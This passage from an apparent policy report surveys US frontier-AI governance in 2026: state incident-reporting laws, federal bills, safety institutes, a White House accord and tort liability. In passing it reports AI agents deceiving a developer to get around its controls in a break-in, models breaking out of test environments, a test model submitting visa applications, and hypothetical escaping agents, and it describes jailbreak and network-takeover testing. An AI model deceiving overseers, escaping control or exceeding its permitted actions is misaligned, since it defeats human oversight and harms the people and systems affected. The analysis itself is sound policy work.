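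In New York and Illinois, the time limit for reporting an incident starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the company can't gain time by investigating slowly.

Failing to report the deception is a violation, though the deception itself is not. If the company told nobody, and this was its first violation, it could be fined at most $1 million in each state, for a total of $3 million, or 0.15 per cent of its annual revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with the same revenue could be fined up to 3 per cent of it, or $60 million. A false public statement about the incident would be a further violation. The states' penalties for hiding an incident fall on the company, and none of the three laws provides for prison.

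All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the clauses that set penalties for not reporting apply only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid the same deception would break the law in all three states without risking a penalty under those clauses.

Deception during a test designed to elicit it may still become known in other ways. If the test was part of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, the company would have to summarise the results when it released the model. If the assessment covered internal use, the company would send a summary to the state even if it never released the model.

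SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so it would probably count only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet. It is unclear how much California has done with SB 53, partly because its public records law does not give access to incident reports or to covered employees' reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 2027. New York's reports are due from 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

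### The fight over pre-emption

Congress can override state laws on AI, and the Trump administration and many AI companies have wanted it to. But in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening trade between states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order. Illinois enacted its own AI safety law on 6 July 2026, despite the administration's strong opposition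 to such laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Supporters of pre-emption say that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Lawyers who advise the companies disagree about how fragmented the rules have become. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three similar laws have effectively created a national standard. The differences are manageable so far, because a company that reported every incident within 72 hours and paid for one annual audit would meet the strictest version of each duty.

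The states have also offered a compromise by allowing their officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's own. Illinois would do so only if the federal standard also required equivalent outside audits.

In Congress, federal regulation became conditional on pre-empting state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had motivated her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their draft Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, would have pre-empted state laws for three years. DLA Piper's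 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the pre-empted laws could include all three frontier laws.

The draft drew opposition from both sides. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it pre-empts, and that this one fell short. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan kept a version of pre-emption in the bill they introduced in July. By December, none of the three leading federal bills would pre-empt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

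### Federal bills, from disclosure to blocking a model

The Great American AI Act draft resembled the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, issue safety reports before releasing new models, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. The draft also required audits by "independent verification organisations", private bodies that CAISI would license. The draft would have established CAISI in law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*.

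The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, went further. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as wanting to focus oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". The bill sorted companies by revenue and spending on AI development, measured over three years. Large developers were those with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. Very large developers were those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

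The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough for its anticipated benefits to outweigh that risk. This is a cost-benefit test of the kind Sunstein favours, but the bill's summary gives verifiers no method for weighing a new medicine against a small chance of mass death.

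The company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in revenue, would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would not need a permanent verifier, but it would still face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If it reported an incident 30 days late, it could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

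The July bill also created a power to stop a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A verifier that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, restricting the model's development, release or use inside the company. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order expires after 45 days.
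3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The company can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Anyone who violated an order would have faced a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would have been crimes. The bill would also have barred federal officials from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Because the burden of proof lay with the government, the bill was less precautionary than medicine licensing.

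Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act drops the ban on stronger state laws. It still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said she is still talking to him.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing through its arrangement with AI companies. Licensing puts the burden on the developer, and the government could keep a model off the market even if nothing had gone wrong.

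The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, which Targeted News Service carried. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

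The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. It would let CAISI order companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing and other resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. This comes close to what the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories asked for in July.

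| Bill | Who checks models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private verifiers, for very large developers | Temporary emergency order, which the government must justify |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Private verifiers | Power to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Refusal of the approval needed for release |
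| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Emergency halt, or a block on release |

AI companies have tried to influence this legislation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it even harder to legally prevent the release of a dangerous model. A company that fears a hazard can still prefer a rule that is easy to comply with, so the draft is better evidence of Anthropic's interests than of its beliefs.

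None of these bills is law, and opponents blocked a separate one that would have created an AI Safety Board. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If the SAFE AI Act became law now, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the emergency power would be available almost at once.

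### Is disclosure enough?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the states' approach. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A safety test that lawmakers wrote into a statute in 2024 might be useless for a 2026 model. Disclosure lets companies update their methods and lets outsiders compare them. Disclosure also costs little. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

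However, if the best companies were already doing most of what the law requires, it changes little about how they treat a dangerous model. Rep. Sara Jacobs made this complaint in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

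The states mainly address this by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. One flaw in this approach is that it rewards vague promises. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to withhold any model that reaches a specific score on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

The other is that companies may change their frameworks, and have 30 days to publish a material change and explain why they made it. A company could drop a promise on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July. It would have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, and could not make misleading statements in the meantime, but no state official could use these laws to stop the release.

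Transparency still has value if someone uses the information. An investor, an insurer or a journalist can put pressure on a company whose framework is worse than its competitors', and a legislature that reads incident reports for a few years can write better rules. But this takes time, and supporters of the federal bills think there may not be much. The risk with those bills is instead that a Secretary of Commerce could block a harmless model by mistake or to help a politically favoured competitor. The July FRONTIER Act included a hearing and court review to guard against that.

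Another complaint is that fear is driving the laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it, and blamed it for a frenzy of state rules. His accusation combines Andreessen's two charges of panic and self-interest.

Some politicians do sound alarmed. Schiff wrote that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called it "science fiction come to life" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The strongest federal bills came within months of the Hugging Face break-in, which also suggests that alarm helped produce them. But the break-in did happen, and Schiff was responding to warnings from the companies themselves.

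The charge of hysteria fits the state laws less well, because they were made slowly and calmly. More than a year and a half passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, with a veto and an expert report in between, whereas the House of Commons passed the Dangerous Dogs Bill in one day. SB 53 begins with the benefits of AI for medicine and wildfire prevention, and contains no folk devil. In Illinois, the House sponsor Daniel Didech compared the act to the safeguards that governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald.

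### Who has to answer under the American measures

The table applies the five questions as of early December 2026.

| Question | SB 1047 | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE and MONITOR Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Developers | Developers, mainly large ones | Developers, in tiers | Developers |
| Before or after harm? | Before, with larger penalties after harm | Before, with incident reports afterwards | Before | Before |
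| Instrument | Tests, audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Disclosure and incident reports; audits in Illinois | Disclosure, audits, emergency orders | Evaluations, with standards (SAFE) or licences (MONITOR) |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | State agencies and attorneys general | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Commerce Department |
| Ground | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard |
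| Binding? | No, vetoed | California yes; the others from January 2027 | No | No |

All of these measures are industry regulation. They differ in how far they go beyond disclosure, but each puts its main duties on companies. The criminal penalty in the July FRONTIER Act, which could apply to an individual employee, comes closest to a crackdown. But it would punish someone who knowingly defied an order about a particular model, after the government had stated its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. The Sanders bill would go much further, because its prison terms do not depend on such an order.

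## Government safety institutes and the White House accord with AI companies

Until Congress passes one of those bills, the US government has no general power to test advanced AI models before release. Britain's government has no such power either. Each country relies on a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models with the developers' consent and develops testing methods and standards. In 2026 President Trump added a classified review of new models and an accord with six companies, neither of which carries penalties. But in June his administration used export law against Anthropic, and the company withdrew two models.

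### How a safety institute tests a model

The British and American institutes work in broadly the same way.

1. *Access.* The institute signs an agreement with a developer, whose staff let it query a model before release. Some developers also supply a version without the usual safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models both before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
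2. *Testing.* Staff examine whether the model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether it might escape its developer's control, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. They use question sets, long tasks that the model carries out with software tools, and specialists who try to make it misbehave.
3. *Reporting.* The developer hears the results privately, ideally in time to fix problems before release. The institute may publish a summary that leaves out anything useful to an attacker. The American agreements did not require it to publish anything.
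4. *Response.* The developer decides what to do. Neither institute can fine a company or delay a release, though it can warn other parts of government.

Developers sometimes act on the results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American testers had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. Used together, the flaws let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This was an easy case, because the company wanted the flaws gone as much as the testers did. A voluntary arrangement would come under far more strain if testers found that a model was too dangerous to sell.

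In April 2026, the British institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network that its staff had built. The attack required 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and staff estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

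Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore showed that Mythos could take over a small, poorly defended network on its own, but not that it could defeat a bank's security team. Anthropic had already limited the model to selected organisations, so the test did not determine its release.

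### What the new names changed

Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The change narrowed the institute's remit and brought it closer to the police and security services, but its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control continued, and its tests of frontier models remained much the same.

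The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign models, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

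Its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September reflected the new priorities. Testers compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When they used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This was useful safety research, and the Commerce Department also used it to warn customers against using Chinese AI.

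On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies use the new term for AI in general, whereas the open letters use it for systems far beyond human ability. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name.

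By then the centre had more serious problems than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress inconvenient findings, although others hope being closer to the president will bring more money.

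The two institutes belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. The members run joint tests and compare methods, but the network can't require anything of a developer. In December 2025 it too replaced "safety" in its name, with "measurement, evaluation and science". Its members outside the United States depend on American companies for access to most of the leading models, and so, indirectly, on the American government.

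### The classified review

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a separate review. It told several agencies to develop a secret benchmark of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

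An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Trump put off signing it after industry and his former adviser David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), treats the review as a continuation of the voluntary commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023, with the emphasis moved to cybersecurity. The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention the centre that had been testing models since 2024.

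The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a good deal to the British institute. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that lower-cost open models would be exempt, a detail that emerged from a White House meeting with technology companies.

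Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it. But developers need to know whether they face a review, so Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified and publishing a simpler screen based on computing power or capabilities. The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a crude screen of this kind.

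### Does the government approve models before release?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models anywhere in the world (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On its face, the letter also covered British government testers. Anthropic responded by disabling both models (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

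Two weeks later the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department recorded in its letter Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The article describes the original order of 12 June as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. The department later withdrew the controls altogether, after reviewing the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

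OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but it released the model only to a small group of partners. Altman wrote that the government had requested this. On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the letter to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. People elsewhere in politics agree with it about the licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the programme an involuntary approval regime in late June. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the free-market International Center for Law & Economics, had warned on the day Trump signed the order that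 the review could become gatekeeping that favoured established companies.

There is less public evidence of a settled system of approval than this agreement suggests. The Anthropic case was closer to a recall, since the letter arrived after the models were out. GPT-5.6 is therefore the only clear case in which officials held back a release and then permitted it. OpenAI may have complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, or because it was already working with the government and thought a short delay would do it little harm. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell how many later models went through the same process. The public evidence shows that the government has approved a release in practice, but not that every powerful model now needs its permission.

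The legal basis is also weak. No statute gives the president a general power to license AI models, and Just Security concluded that he could not lawfully have created such a power by executive order without existing authority for it. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the Commerce Department based the letter on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

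Lawyers doubt that this Act applies to a chatbot. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An essay for the Harvard Law Review replies that the letter named the models, not any particular answers or items, and that the department has previously said that potential access alone is not release. Because Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the controls, the argument was never properly tested. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

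A company that refused the voluntary review would break no law, but it would risk a letter like the one Anthropic received. The 2018 Act allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per export control violation and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals, the same maximum as in the Sanders bill. A company could challenge the letter in court, but its product might be off the market in the meantime. It could also lose government business. The Defense Department has been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a separate dispute. These threats work best on companies with government contracts and many foreign customers, and most of the leading American developers have both.

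### What six companies promised

On 29 September, after months in which companies had disclosed break-ins by their own models, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

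- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

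The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord acknowledges that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The four layers closely resemble the rules for company accounts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires listed companies to maintain internal controls and an independent audit committee, and larger ones to have an outside auditor assess those controls. Unlike the accord, the Act also set up a public body to inspect the auditors and allows prison sentences for executives who wilfully certify false reports. Financial auditors can also check accounts against detailed standards that took decades to develop, whereas the AI companies have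 promised to write their standards as they go.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force the following weekend (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen's firm.

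The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other incidents. Clayton and the National Cyber Director were to lead a working group on the accord.

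Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. But its leaders warned companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not say what they would do to a company that reported late. The first case before them was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

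The accord itself had no dates, but on 3 December the Force and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team that checks the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
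| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

Most of these are easy to meet. The second has no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could satisfy it by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The last is only an aim. Illinois's mandatory annual audits, which start in 2028, will be stricter.

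The promises might still have some indirect legal force. American consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving customers, and California's SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore face a penalty for falsely claiming to have commissioned an audit, but probably not for openly withdrawing from the accord.

### An intelligence chief instead of a product regulator

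Clayton has an unusual background for a spy chief. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, during Trump's first term. In November he was also due to temporarily lead the White House cyber office while its nominee awaited confirmation, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. He would then hold both posts that were to lead the accord's working group. But the Director of National Intelligence coordinates spy agencies and has no power to inspect or fine an AI company, so Clayton has to rely on persuasion and on what other departments might do.

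There is a good case for involving the intelligence agencies. They know which foreign governments are trying to steal models, and the NSA employs people who can judge whether a model's hacking skills are new. A product regulator would take years to build that expertise. Publishing the method for testing a model could also help an enemy, a risk that car regulators seldom face.

The main drawback of the classified review is its secrecy. American officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and write national standards, so a manufacturer can dispute the test and a buyer can compare models. An AI developer under the classified review may not know the threshold, and its customers won't see the result. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given a company notice and a hearing, and any order would have expired. Anthropic's letter came with none of these protections, as far as is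 publicly known. In this respect it resembles the preventive measures that Ericson criticised, though a company that loses a month's sales is far better off than a person under curfew.

Security officials may also take a narrow view of the hazard. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal policy from making AI systems behave well to protecting them and the country from attack. The Force's agenda is somewhat wider, as it includes control of models. But the Force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps hospitals, utilities and other essential services defend themselves. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could hamper the Force's work with those services.

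### Precaution or reassurance?

Supporters can see all this as precaution guided by expertise. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the June order laid the groundwork for compulsory rules by creating a benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous. Without one, a government that imposed limits would have to rely on rough substitutes such as computing power. The British evaluations support this view because they measure abilities that a developer has reasons to play down or exaggerate.

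But measuring a hazard is only a step toward precaution. The safety institutes resemble the Vienna Convention, which was worthwhile largely because the Montreal Protocol followed it. Nothing comparable to the protocol has followed from the institutes' work so far, and the American centre is losing staff and publishing less while models become more capable.

Critics argue that the accord offers voluntary reassurance without penalties. The companies wrote much of it into their own safety frameworks years ago, the administration has not explained how it will check compliance, and any developer can decline to sign. The Congressional Research Service similarly says the classified review could miss dangerous models if major developers don't participate or if 30 days is too short.

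The second view is currently more convincing for the accord, but would be less so if the Force published the audits or acted against a company that missed a deadline. The institutes fit the first view better because they have expertise but no authority. The export letter fits neither view, because it had plenty of authority and the government did not publish the expert assessment behind it. A system that combined public tests with a legal power to act on them would be a stronger precaution than any of the three.

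### The five questions

As of early December 2026, the answers differ more in whether a measure binds than in whom it addresses.

| Question | Institute testing | Classified review | Export letter to Anthropic | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Developers that agree | Developers that agree | One company | Six companies |
| Before or after harm? | Mostly before | Before | Before any known serious harm, but after release | Before, with incident reports planned |
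| Instrument | Tests and reports | Secret benchmark, early access | Export licence | Internal controls, audits, board review |
| Enforcer | None | None formally | Commerce Department | None; the Force follows up |
| Ground | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard to national security | Uncertain hazard, after several incidents |
| Binding? | No | Not on paper | Yes, until withdrawn | No |

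The export letter is an unusual form of industry regulation because it applied to one company instead of every developer. It stopped short of a crackdown, since the department restricted two products and did not accuse Anthropic of an offence. But a government that can single out one developer can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and the dispute with the Defense Department made some observers suspect that this had happened.

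The June order also contains something closer to a crackdown. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on fraud, identity theft and hacking. The order asks developers to cooperate and threatens only these users with a penalty, which may include prison. The two groups pose different problems, since a developer may release a dangerous model in good faith while a hacker intends the break-in.

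## Making AI developers pay for harm: liability proposals and lawsuits

The White House accord carries no penalties, but courts can already order an AI developer to pay for harm it has caused. This liability is hard to class as either a crackdown or precaution. Like a criminal court, a civil court looks back at an injury and decides who was to blame, but the loser usually pays money instead of going to prison. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful before they hurt anyone.

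### Three kinds of liability

Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, varies among the American states. Three kinds of liability matter most for AI.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A victim who sues has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone by default, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concluded that AI developers already had considerable exposure to negligence claims. In one of its hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. Courts often measure care against good industry practice, so *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal weight. The promises in the accord might gain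 legal weight in the same way.

Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve it for a few unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Judges seldom add activities to the list, especially ones that have become common.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. It is strict in some respects and close to negligence in others. Most states have not settled whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that product liability is also generally limited to things a company has sold or distributed.

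Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's internal test and wrecks the pumps at a waterworks. Under negligence, the waterworks has to show that the developer contained or monitored the agent carelessly. Under strict liability, it only has to show that the agent caused the damage. It would probably recover nothing under product liability, because the developer had not yet supplied the agent to anyone.

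### Shavell's comparison with regulation

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that bear on whether a government should control a risk through liability or through rules.

Two of the four factors usually favour liability. A company that knows more than officials about its own activities can choose better precautions than they would prescribe. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator supervises careful and careless companies alike. The other two favour regulation, because some companies could not pay for all the harm they might do and some victims will never sue.

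For frontier AI, three of the four factors strengthen the case for regulation. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login is stolen may never find out that AI was involved. Supervision need not be very expensive when only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The fourth factor, knowledge, still favours liability because developers understand their models better than officials do, but even developers poorly understand how a model might escape their control.

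Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and those who cause harm may escape paying for it. Ramakrishnan has moved towards the same position. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern AI. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that compulsory rules with independent checks were urgently needed.

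### A company that cannot pay

The second of Shavell's factors, inability to pay, is the most serious problem for anyone who wants liability to prevent an AI catastrophe. Suppose that a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and that the developer has $10 billion. The expected harm is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payout is only

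0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

A safety measure that cost $30 million and removed the risk would leave society $70 million better off on balance, but it would be a bad investment for the company, which would spend $30 million to avoid an expected bill of $10 million.

Stricter liability does not solve this. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1 per cent chance of destroying $1 trillion of property and the other with a 1 per cent chance of destroying $5 trillion. Either loss would ruin a developer worth less than $1 trillion, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release and will choose the more profitable one.

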